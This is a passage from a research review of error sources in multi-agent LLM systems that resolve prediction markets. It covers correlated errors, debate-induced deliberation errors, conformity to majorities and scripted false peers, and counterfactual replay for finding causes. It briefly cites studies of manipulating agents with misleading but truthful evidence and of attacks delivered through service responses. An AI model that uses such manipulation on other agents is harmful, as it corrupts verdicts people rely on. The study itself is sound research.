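All of these measures require the right answers, which a resolver does not have when it settles a market. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without those answers, by asking models about pairs of claims where exactly one is true.

In one pair of contradictory claims, the first is that 61 is less than 72 and the second is that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and we can tell this without checking the arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is called the *consistency floor* because the true rate of false agreement cannot be lower.

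Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim. The rate of false agreement is 10%, and the floor, which can be calculated without an answer key, is 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one model rejected the true claim. If both rejected it, their answers are consistent but completely wrong, and can't be distinguished from two correct answers without the key.

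The floor detected a modest part of the problem. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was typically false, and the floor could prove this for 2% to 11%. (Gorbett and colleagues had first corrected for the models' tendency to say yes.)

A resolver could put each question to its agents in both forms, asking whether Powell hosted an episode and whether the season ended without Powell hosting one. The agents that read the incomplete lists would presumably answer NO to the first and YES to the second. These answers are consistent, so they would pass the check. The check would be more useful for catching careless answers than for catching errors caused by a misleading packet.

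### A correlation of 0.77 in forecasting

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) concludes that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, though made by different companies, are in effect "a single oracle with noise". The models estimated probabilities for 568 resolved Metaculus questions without searching. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

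This number is not comparable with Kota's correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 because the two studies measure error differently. Kota recorded whether each answer was right or wrong, while Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 or 0) from the forecast. Two models' errors on the same question therefore both include the same outcome, which is enough to make them correlated. For example, two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have identical errors and a correlation of 1, even though all they share is a lack of information.

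The effect is large even when forecasts vary. Suppose that half of the events happen, and that two forecasters give numbers unrelated to the events and to each other, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and the variance of each forecast is 0.0625, so the errors have a correlation of $0.25/0.3125$, or 0.80. The models in Spiro's study did better than these forecasters, but the example shows that a correlation of 0.77 is not in itself evidence of a shared bias. Spiro compares the 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which is fair only if the human studies calculated errors in the same way and on similar questions.

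Spiro has better evidence that the models are biased in the same direction. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen, GPT-4o by 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14.

### What makes agents wrong together

Spiro lists three possible causes of shared error: overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback, and similar architecture. The study could not separate their effects. For a resolver, there are at least three more possible causes: shared evidence, shared instructions, and something misleading in the question itself.

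Agents still share some errors when the evidence is complete. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested 28 models on four tasks. One task was to decide whether a given sentence supported or refuted a claim. Since that sentence contained the evidence needed, a retrieval failure could not explain the models' errors.

Li and Hai report a *latent correlation*, which treats each yes-or-no answer as a hidden score falling on one side of a cutoff and estimates how closely two models' scores are related. It averaged about 0.6 over the four tasks for open-weight models from different families. Latent correlations are higher than ordinary ones, so Kota's figures would be roughly 0.78 to 0.90 on this scale. After adjusting for capability and task, Li and Hai found no clear effect of belonging to the same family.

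For eight leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the latent correlation on refuted claims was 0.90 when they answered without reasoning first. When Li and Hai let them reason step by step, it was 0.84, a difference small enough to be chance. So strong models appear to misread short, complete evidence together, unless the benchmark's labels are wrong on those items.

Shared training is only one possible explanation for correlated errors, because people working independently also make the same mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write a missile-launch program from the same specification, without communicating. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, running 48 programs on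 a million random inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

Ron and colleagues then read the code to find out why, which few studies of shared error do. Most of the shared failures came from the check for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle sometimes contains them. A less common cause was an ambiguity in the specification, which allowed two ways of measuring an angle whose results differ slightly after rounding.

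Changing the agent software made only a modest difference. Among pairs of programs that had both failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs written with the same software (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs written with different software (55%). A tempting shortcut can apparently mislead programmers and models of many kinds, just as the word "finished" might mislead any hurried reader about whether a bridge was open.

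True evidence can mislead agents in the same way if it suggests a false connection. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested agents that read a shared feed. They accepted a rumour more than half the time, even when a judge with access to the original material made the final decision. Agents can give different explanations that all depend on the same unverified connection, so three arguments may amount to one piece of evidence.

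The way researchers run a test can also create patterns that look like shared ignorance. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Within one model, such groups appeared only when all questions in a run used the same random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond general skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one very small model. Kota's three agents all had the same prompt, so odd wording in it could have affected all of them.

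One possible cause is its instruction to rely on definitive evidence, which may encourage agents to answer NO whenever confirmation is missing. In Kota's examples of a retrieval gap, a timing error, a fabrication and a shared bias, the correct answer was YES and all three agents said NO. Spiro's models, by contrast, expected too many events to happen. This suggests the caution comes from the task or the instructions rather than from a general tendency of language models, although four hand-picked examples are weak evidence. Kota could check by counting how many of the 114 unanimous errors were NO answers.

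A general lean towards NO could not alone produce the correlations. Suppose every error was a wrong NO, and each agent independently missed 44% of the YES questions. The overall error rate would be 18%, but the correlation would be only about 0.32. For the correlation to reach 0.53 or more, the agents have to miss the same YES questions, as they would if all three were cautious and read the same incomplete packets.

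Kota's design cannot test this explanation, because every agent always received the same packet. A better design would run two separate searches for each question and give both packets to every model. If switching packets changed the errors more than switching models did, the evidence would be the main cause. If the models still made the same mistakes even when both packets contained the answer, those mistakes would be correlated misreadings.

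## Errors that arise when agents discuss

A wrong verdict is a *deliberation error* if a vote on the agents' first answers, given before they saw one another's, would have been right.

A deliberation error occurs when a vote on the agents' first answers would have given the right verdict, but discussion leads them to a wrong one. Suppose a market is about whether a town library will reopen by 30 June, and the library does reopen by then. Three agents first answer YES, YES and NO, so a vote would give YES. After reading one another's reasons, one of the YES agents switches to NO, and the verdict is now wrong. If the agents had started with NO, NO and YES and all ended at NO, the discussion would have failed to correct a mistake, but this would not be a deliberation error, because a vote would also have given NO.

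When three agents answer a yes-or-no question, a lone dissenter who gives in never changes the majority verdict. Giving in can still do harm, because a two-to-one split is a sign that the question is hard, and that sign disappears once everyone agrees.

Agents can go wrong in a discussion in several ways. An agent may switch to the majority's answer simply because the others agree. It may yield to a confident argument, such as a firm statement that a library has not "reopened" until every floor is open. It may also accept a false claim, such as that the council postponed the opening. The group can also lose information that only one agent holds, as when the only agent that has read the reopening notice never mentions it. This loss is usually a missed correction rather than a deliberation error, because a vote without discussion would have gone wrong too.

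### Did persuasion lower the accuracy of Kota's debate?

The majority vote scored 82.9% and the debate 76.1%, a gap of 81 questions. The counts in Kota's study suggest that the gap has a cause other than persuasion, which is Kota's explanation.

The three agents changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers in the second round. They changed 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two correct answers.

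Those 88 changes fell on 83 questions, so at most five questions had more than one change. On 58 of these questions, the agents disagreed at first and agreed at the end. If only one agent changed its answer on such a question, it must have been the lone dissenter, and the majority verdict stayed the same. The discussion can therefore have reversed the verdict on at most five of the 58 questions and the 25 others, or 30 in all. Even if all 30 verdicts went from right to wrong, a vote on the debate run's first answers would have scored only 78.6%.

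Most of the gap must therefore have existed before the agents read one another's answers. The study does not include this comparison, so the error counts below are calculated from its percentages.

| | Voting run | Debate run |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with unanimous first answers | 978 | 1,002 |
| Wrong verdicts on those questions | 114 | 198 |
| Questions with split first answers | 211 | 187 |
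| Wrong verdicts on those questions | 89 | 86 |
| All wrong verdicts | 203 | 284 |

The debate run made 81 more errors than the voting run. It made 84 more on questions where the agents agreed from the start and three fewer on questions where they were split. The 198 errors are counted from final verdicts, but reversing a unanimous verdict takes at least two changed answers, so the count before the discussion can differ by at most five.

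The individual agents' scores show the same pattern. With their revisions undone, the OpenAI model was 75.2% accurate before the exchange, and DeepSeek and Llama were each 76.2% accurate. The same models had scored between 81.2% and 82.4% when working alone in the other run, so each had lost five to seven points before it saw another agent's answer.

The likely reason is a difference in the instructions. Kota describes the first round of the debate as identical to the voting process, but the prompts in the appendix differ. The voting prompt called for a decision "based on the provided evidence", while the debate prompt used the wording "based only on the evidence provided". The debate prompt also required detailed step-by-step reasoning and described the evidence as coming from reputable sources. Agents that take "only" literally could be even more inclined to answer NO when confirmation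 is missing. Comparing the share of NO answers among the unanimous errors in the two runs would test this.

A debate system's prompt can lower a model's accuracy even without a debate. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama 3.3 answered a set of factual questions by itself, their debate system's prompt lowered its accuracy from 64% to 53%.

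Kota also reports a significance test, which found that the difference between the vote and the debate was far too large to be due to chance. The test does not establish what caused the difference. The two runs reached different verdicts on 154 questions, and on at least 71 of those no agent had changed its answer.

The paper also argues that debate did the most harm to the OpenAI model, whose errors were least correlated with the others'. That model abandoned 26 right answers and corrected 16 wrong ones. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six. DeepSeek corrected nine wrong answers and abandoned three right ones. By subtraction, Llama must have corrected 18 and abandoned 16, although the paper says that only DeepSeek benefited.

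A rerun would settle the matter if the agents received the voting run's saved answers as their first round and then completed only the second round. Both systems would start from the same answers, so any loss of accuracy would have to come from the second round.

The discussion brought no measurable gain. On the 187 disputed questions, about half of the agents' first answers were right. If all the changes fell on those questions, the agents gave up about 15% of their right answers and 16% of their wrong ones, so reading the other side did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They probably changed so few because they were instructed to stand firm unless they found a specific error. A debate with a looser prompt might do more good or more harm.

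### Some agents change their minds without any discussion

A before-and-after comparison can mislead even when both verdicts start from the same first answers, because models often change an answer when asked to look again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave five agents, all built on GPT-4o, 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where the agents disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions. In one it only reconsidered its own answer, in another it also saw the other agents' answers, and in the last it saw their reasoning as well.

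Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Without this comparison, many of those changes would have seemed to result from the other agents' influence. Of the answers that did not change, 29% changed to another agent's answer once the agent saw what the others had said. Of these 960 changes, 295 were from right to wrong, 349 from wrong to right, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

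Reading one another's full reasoning improved the accuracy of the agents' majority vote no more than reconsidering alone did. The vote was right on 76.2% of all 4,900 questions at first, and on 77.35% after either process. Someone who compared only the votes before and after discussion would therefore attribute a gain of about one point to the discussion. The majority was right on 107 questions only after full discussion and on another 107 only after reconsidering alone. The discussion also used 57% more tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

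Those 107 new errors, about 2% of the questions, are the closest thing in this literature to a direct count of deliberation errors. However, the agents were five copies of one model and had only one round of exchange. Models also vary greatly in how often they change their answers when asked to reconsider. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

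Repeating an answer is sometimes enough to make a model change its own, whether or not the repeated answer is attributed to a speaker. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six small open models of up to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, read six lines asserting the wrong answer it had rated most plausible, and answered again.

When asked only to double-check, with no answer inserted, the models gave up 10.3% of their right answers. They gave up 66.5% when inserted lines said only "The answer is B", with no speaker. Attributing the lines to a panel of expert professors raised the rate to 79.4%, while attributing them to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered it to 57.4%. Repeating one line could be more persuasive than adding more speakers. Three agents in a debate that quote the same sentence from the same article may therefore sway a fourth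 as if they had found three separate pieces of evidence.

Part of this effect is plain instability. The models abandoned 25.7% of their right answers even when all six lines asserted the right answer, and 19.7% when given six neutral reminders, such as to review the question carefully. Larger models may be steadier, although among the three Qwen models tested, the larger ones were more susceptible.

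### Yielding to a majority

The majority view strongly influences agents' answers. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues used the answer key to control how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% when no peers were right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

Conforming to the majority is harmless when the majority is right. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a study using logic problems, reports that agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents facing an incorrect majority did much worse, by an amount that depended on the model. Groups seldom overturned a wrong majority, but when they did, it contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change. On a yes-or-no question, three agents can do better by discussing than by voting only when they overturn a wrong majority.

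*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compares each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of debate. The study built ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested them on common-sense questions, exam questions and school arithmetic. The table gives the change in percentage points after debate for five of the groups.

| Group | Common sense | Exam questions | Arithmetic |
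|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| One GPT, two Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

All ten groups lost accuracy on common-sense questions, seven on exam questions and four on arithmetic, though many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error. Across the experiments, agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff for correct answers did not reduce these changes.

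Wynn and colleagues used the right baseline for the group's verdict but did not ask the agents to reconsider alone. The small models in Hu and Qu's study, which included the same Llama model, lost one in ten of their right answers when simply asked to double-check. Asking twice could therefore account for some of the damage in the table. The debate prompt also invited agents to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer, which is almost the opposite of Kota's instruction to stand firm.

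More capable models also yield to a united group, though less often. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after a conversation in which scripted peers all supported the same wrong answer. They call the result a "Mandela effect", after the widespread false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. GPT-5 gave up 27% of its right answers, Claude 4 Sonnet 15% and DeepSeek-V3.1 61%.

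In a second version, the peers had roles. One introduced the wrong answer, another invented supporting details, a third stressed that everyone agreed, a fourth posed as an expert, and a fifth expressed doubt before being persuaded. GPT-5's rate rose slightly to 31% and Claude's more than doubled to 35%. DeepSeek's fell to 48%, which suggests that an elaborate story is not always more convincing than simple agreement.

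The table below lists the shares of right answers that became wrong. The figures for Kota and for Hao and colleagues are calculated from their counts.

| Study | What the agent saw before answering again | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kota | Two other agents' answers and reasons | 1.7%, or about 15% on disputed questions |
| Hao and colleagues | Only a request to reconsider | 23.6% |
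| Hao and colleagues | Four other agents' answers, counting only answers that survived reconsideration | 20.1% |
| Hu and Qu | Only a request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Hu and Qu | A wrong answer repeated six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Scripted peers without roles, all wrong | 15–69%, depending on the model |

The highest rates come from experiments in which every message was deliberately wrong. They measure how far wrong messages can sway a model, not how often a working system will fail. In a real debate, the peers are right much of the time, and some changes of answer are corrections. Hao and colleagues' figures cover only questions on which the agents disagreed, which were harder than average.

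### Yielding to a confident argument

Agents are more likely to change their answer when an opponent is confident. *CRAwDAD* (2025) had two models debate questions about cause and effect and state their confidence as they went. A model conceded more often to a more confident opponent, and after conceding it was often more confident in the new answer than it had been in its original one. It is unclear whether the confident arguments were better or whether the models were responding to the stated confidence itself. The prompt had told the models to be confident, and neither ever reported confidence below 60%.

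The same debates corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with over 90% confidence, so a confident answer can still be corrected. Yielding to a confident opponent is a good policy if confident opponents are usually right.

Whether an AI judge's confidence is a good guide to accuracy depends on where that confidence comes from. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave AI judges a prior belief, either well founded or mistaken, and had them assess a debate. After the debate, the judges were 4 to 13 points more confident in answers that fitted the belief. Confidence was a good guide to accuracy for judges with a well-founded belief, but judges with a mistaken belief were less confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

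A resolver could run into the same problem. An agent that misreads the criteria may be very confident because the evidence is clear under its reading. Another agent that reads them correctly may see that the evidence is thin and report a lower number. If the cautious agent defers to the confident one, the misreading spreads.

### When one agent has read something false

The other agents may also accept a false claim when no agent is trying to deceive them. Becker and colleagues studied this with groups of three copies of the same model, either Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B. Some agents received a short passage, presented as extra information, that supported a wrong answer. The questions covered common sense, moral judgement and facts that take several steps to work out.

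This experiment is especially useful because it compares each debate with a majority vote among three independent answers from the same model. For debates in which one, two or three agents had read the false passage, the same number of independent answers came from a model that had read it. Two informed agents and one misinformed agent would usually reach the right answer by voting, so a debate among them isn't necessarily robust just because it usually reaches the right answer.

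With one misinformed agent, debate was never clearly better than voting without debate. On moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the debate ended in a vote. The misinformed agent would have lost a vote without debate, but in discussion it sometimes persuaded a peer. This meets the strict definition of a deliberation error, except that the baseline used fresh answers rather than the debaters' own first answers.

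With two or three misinformed agents, the result mostly reversed. Debate beat the vote by up to 24 points for GLM and GPT-OSS. For Llama, debate also helped on moral questions but lost about 7 points on common-sense questions. When no agent had read a false passage, debate and voting did not differ significantly in 16 of 18 comparisons.

The gain appeared even in groups where all three agents had read the false passage, so it cannot depend on one agent having better evidence. Agents in the debates had several turns to reconsider, while each independent sample was a single answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from the kind of reconsidering that Hao and colleagues found in agents working alone. A baseline in which misinformed agents reconsidered by themselves would separate this effect from the effect of discussion.

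The misinformed agents spread their errors by disagreeing often, not by being unusually persuasive. In the first exchange, an informed agent was generally less likely to adopt a dissenting peer's answer if that peer was misinformed than if it was informed. But a misinformed agent disagreed with its peers in 50–93% of pairs, compared with 7–39% for an informed agent, so it had many more chances to change a peer's answer. On average, each debate had between 0.17 and 0.53 switches towards the misinformed agent's answer, and 0.03 to 0.15 towards that of a dissenting informed peer.

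Misinformed agents were also more persuasive when they spoke last. Peers that disagreed with a misinformed agent then adopted its answer in 24–62% of cases, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first. In groups of five, only 10–36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer had the right one at their last turn. Informed majorities usually won by outvoting the misinformed agents rather than convincing them.

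These effects are probably larger than they would be in a typical resolver. Becker and colleagues used only passages that two checking models had judged likely to mislead, and those passages did much more damage than the rest. In Kota's system, a false article would reach all three agents, because they shared one packet. One agent alone can be misinformed when the agents search separately, as in FutureSearch's resolver, or when one of them invents a claim.

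Errors can also arise when agents pass an answer along a chain, each working on the previous agent's text. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) reports that unsupported claims became less common at each step in such a system, which suggests that later agents were removing or correcting them. But factual accuracy and answer quality fell as well, so the agents seem to have lost correct information along with the unsupported claims. A falling rate of unsupported claims is therefore not enough to show that a discussion is improving the answer.

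### Information that only one agent holds

Letting agents search separately should help, since one agent may find a page that the others missed. But the group benefits only if that agent mentions the page and the others pay attention to it.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 tasks to test this. In one of them, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that the town to the east has shelter and volunteers, that the city to the west has hotels with supplies, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to the hill in the north. Each agent also knows one fact that the others do not: the river is almost level with the bridge to the west, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading into the tunnel to the east, or a massive fire blocks the truck.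 Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the agents should choose the hill, which is still accessible by road.

Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent that had all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Discussion helped, since accuracy beforehand was between 8% and 22% depending on the model, and a vote without discussion would have done worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 45 points from discussion, while GPT-5 Nano gained nothing. Most of these failures are therefore missed corrections under the strict definition.

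The agents could use the facts but had trouble sharing them. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 3.7% in an ordinary discussion and 92.6% when the software made every agent disclose everything it knew in the first round. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. Asking for disclosure worked less well. In a separate test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups told to share all information scored 46.7%, compared with 73.3% for an agent that started with all the facts.

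Weaker groups tended to settle quickly on the option that the shared facts favoured. Larger groups were not better at finding the missing facts. Discussion added 35 points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups had different tasks.

The tasks exaggerate the problem, because Li and colleagues selected them so that the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer and few agents could succeed alone. People also found such tasks hard. On three of them, human groups were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, while individuals given all the facts were right 60.4% of the time.

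The result supports pooling a resolver's documents before any agent answers. Software can collect the pages from three separate searches into one packet, without relying on an agent to recognise that its page is the one that matters.

### Where discussion helped

Different models can benefit from discussion even when they have the same information. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast 202 real events, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. The researchers scored the median of the three forecasts by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better.

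| Group | Information | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant (p = 0.017). The evidence is modest because Schneider and Schramm ran four such tests and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Still, the copies also had a chance to reconsider and did not improve, so reconsidering alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Giving each model different information did not noticeably increase the gain. The extra information had not improved the models' forecasts to begin with, so they had little of value to pool.

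*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that discussion improved accuracy beyond the effect of averaging. Averages often beat individual forecasts, so the models could have improved just by moving towards their group's average. But in all four subject areas, the groups' agreed estimates were more accurate than the plain averages of their three opening estimates. The advantage disappeared when all the agents were the same model, as it had in the forecasting study.

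A resolver may gain less from discussion than a forecaster does. If three agents move their estimate from 60% to 70% and the event happened, the forecast improves, but the resolver's verdict is YES either way. Kota's three agents were different models and did not measurably benefit from discussion, though their instructions discouraged them from changing their answers.

Kota suggests that debate works when agents can check an argument step by step, as in arithmetic, and fails when they must interpret ambiguous evidence. The results of Wynn and colleagues fit this loosely, since six of their ten groups improved on arithmetic and none improved on common sense. The forecasting results fit less well, because the mixed groups improved even though nobody can verify an argument about the future step by step.

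## Classifying an error and finding its cause

Kota describes five types of error and illustrates four of them with one question each, but does not count how many of the voting system's 203 errors belong to each type. Without those counts, a developer can't tell what to fix. For example, the developer should spend money on better search if 150 of the errors were retrieval gaps, but on better models or prompts if 150 were misreadings.

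A useful classification needs definitions that a stranger could apply, a rule for errors with more than one cause, error counts, and evidence that people working separately choose the same labels. Kota's scheme has only the definitions, and they overlap.

Researchers often measure agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

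Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people sort 100 errors into retrieval gaps and everything else. Each calls 70 of them retrieval gaps, and they agree on 80 of the 100. They would agree on 58 by chance, so kappa is only 0.52.

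### Re-sorting the four worked questions

A rater can remove much of the overlap in Kota's scheme by asking whether the packet contained the deciding fact and whether a careful reader of that packet would have answered or abstained.

| Question | Kota's type | Deciding fact in the packet? | What a careful reader would do | Type by these tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glen Powell | Retrieval failure | No | Answer NO if the lists looked complete, otherwise abstain | Retrieval gap |
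| S&P 500 | Temporal reasoning error | No | Abstain, because every source predated the period | Retrieval gap |
| "Star" | Hallucination | Unknown | Answer YES if the word was in the extracts, otherwise abstain | Fabrication by one agent, undecided for the other two |
| Medicaid | Shared bias | Only partly: the size of the cut but not the new law | Abstain, or lean towards YES because the market had closed | Retrieval gap |

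The S&P 500 and Medicaid questions change category. The S&P agents reasoned badly about dates, but better reasoning would have led them to abstain, not to answer YES. A scheme that allows several labels could record both the search fault and the reasoning fault. A scheme that allows only one label needs a rule, such as choosing the earliest fault, here the search one.

"Shared bias" also, unlike the other types, describes how many agents made a mistake rather than what the mistake was. All three agents were wrong on all four questions, so every example in the table is shared. It would be clearer to record separately whether the evidence was there, what each agent did with it, and whether discussion changed the verdict. One could then count how many agents made the same mistake.

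### Changing one thing and running the question again

Even a careful label is a judgment about the cause and could be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence just by reading the record of a finished run. In a security benchmark they examined, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through responses from a service rather than through local files. But 84.6% of the tasks they could label delivered the attack that way, so the high share of successes doesn't show that service responses are the weak point.

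Studying only Kota's errors could mislead in the same way. Suppose raters found that 80% of the packets behind wrong verdicts lacked the necessary evidence. This would be little reason to blame the missing evidence if 80% of the packets behind right verdicts lacked it too, which is possible because agents that answer NO by default are often right.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to restore the agent to an earlier point, change only the suspected cause, and let it continue. This is easier for a resolver like Kota's than for most agents. Kota saved the evidence packets, and in the voting run each agent reads its packet and answers once. A tester can therefore make one of these changes and ask again:

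| Change | What it tests for |
|---|---|
| Add the missing document | Retrieval gap |
| State how each source's date relates to the period | Timing error |
| Restate the criteria in plain words | Invented or unclear criteria |
| Point to the overlooked passage | Misreading |
| Allow "cannot tell" as an answer | A forced guess |
| Count the answers given before the discussion | Deliberation error |

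Consider the question about the word "Star" on Taylor Swift's album. One agent looked for a performer of that name, and the other two reported that the sources did not mention the word. The tester can add the full lyrics, restate the question as "Does the word 'star' occur in the lyrics?", or do both. Kota's program has a full-text mode, but its default limit of 4,000 characters per page would hold only about two songs, so the tester would have to raise it. Nobody has run this test. If the original extracts lacked the word, the likely results are:

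| Lyrics | Question | Agent that looked for a performer | Other two agents | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts | Original | NO | NO | NO |
| Full | Original | NO | YES | YES |
| Extracts | Restated | NO | NO | NO |
| Full | Restated | YES | YES | YES |

Adding the lyrics would correct the group's verdict, so their absence from the packet caused the group's error. It would not correct the first agent's answer, because that agent had two problems, each enough to produce a NO. Correcting its answer would require both adding the lyrics and restating the question. If restating the question alone changed answers to YES, the word must already have been in the extracts, and the retrieval gap would not explain the error.

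In other cases, either of two changes is enough to correct the error. The Medicaid agents lacked a report that the bill had become law, and they overlooked the clue that the market could not have closed early without such a report. Either adding the report or pointing out the clue should correct their error. Because the error required both faults, neither can be singled out as the real cause.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles causes that interact by using Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among several contributors. Let $v$ be 1 if the answer is right after a set of changes and 0 if it is wrong. The share of change $A$, when $B$ is the only other change, is

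$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\,[v(A)-v(\text{none})]+\tfrac12\,[v(A\text{ and }B)-v(B)].$$

This method gives each of the two changes half the credit, whether fixing the error requires both or either one is enough. In the second case, a developer could make the easier change and skip the other. The full table of results is more useful than the shares of credit because it shows which case applies.

### Controls for a rerun

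A model may answer differently when it gets the same prompt twice, so the tester also has to rerun the unchanged question. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several corrected versions of it leads to success. That rule is risky on yes-or-no questions because a rerun can succeed by chance. If an unchanged rerun has a 20% chance of giving the right answer, at least one of five corrected versions will succeed 67% of the time even if the corrections do nothing. *Causal Agent Replay* instead compares how often each outcome occurs, which makes this mistake less likely.

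Restoring an agent to an earlier point can also fail without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random, and restored each one five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position of the random number generator. When the researchers restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

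Kota's agents used no tools during a run, so this fault should not arise, but models on a company's servers may still vary between runs. Running each condition several times would address this variation. Testing the 114 unanimous errors with three agents, four conditions and ten runs each would take 13,680 calls, about four times as many as the original voting run took.

Any added text could change an answer simply by making the packet longer, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp include a neutral text of equal length among their proposed manipulations. A document added to fill a gap in the evidence should also supply only the missing information. An article announcing that the market had resolved YES would correct almost any wrong NO, including one caused by misreading.

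### General schemes for agent failures

The best-known classification of failures in groups of agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues built it from the records of seven systems. Its 14 failure modes fall under faulty system design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) condenses MAST to four categories for software developers who want to repair a failed run.

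Two later schemes deal more directly with factual questions. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) marked the faulty passages in runs by agent systems that searched the web for answers. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified debates that ended in a wrong answer.

| Scheme | Material | Categories | Errors with several causes | Check on the labels |
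|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kota | Wrong answers to market questions | 5 | No rule | None reported |
| Cemri and colleagues | 1,642 runs | 14 | Several labels | Kappa of 0.88 between people, 0.77 for a model as annotator |
| *Repair or Resample?* | Failed runs | 4 | Several labels, one of them primary | Kappa of 0.62 on the primary label |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,790 runs | 18 | One label per faulty passage | Two experts per run |
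| Pitre and colleagues | 3,211 failed debates | 6 broad, 24 narrower | Several labels | Overlap of 0.82 on broad labels, 0.73 on fine ones |

People seem to agree more on which faults are present than on which one matters most. Kappa for MAST's labels was 0.88, falling to 0.79 on systems not used to develop it. Kappa was only 0.62 when the raters for *Repair or Resample?* had to pick a primary category, although those categories come from MAST. Having to pick one probably explains the lower agreement, but the raters and runs also differed. All three raters agreed on the step where the failure began in 74% of cases.

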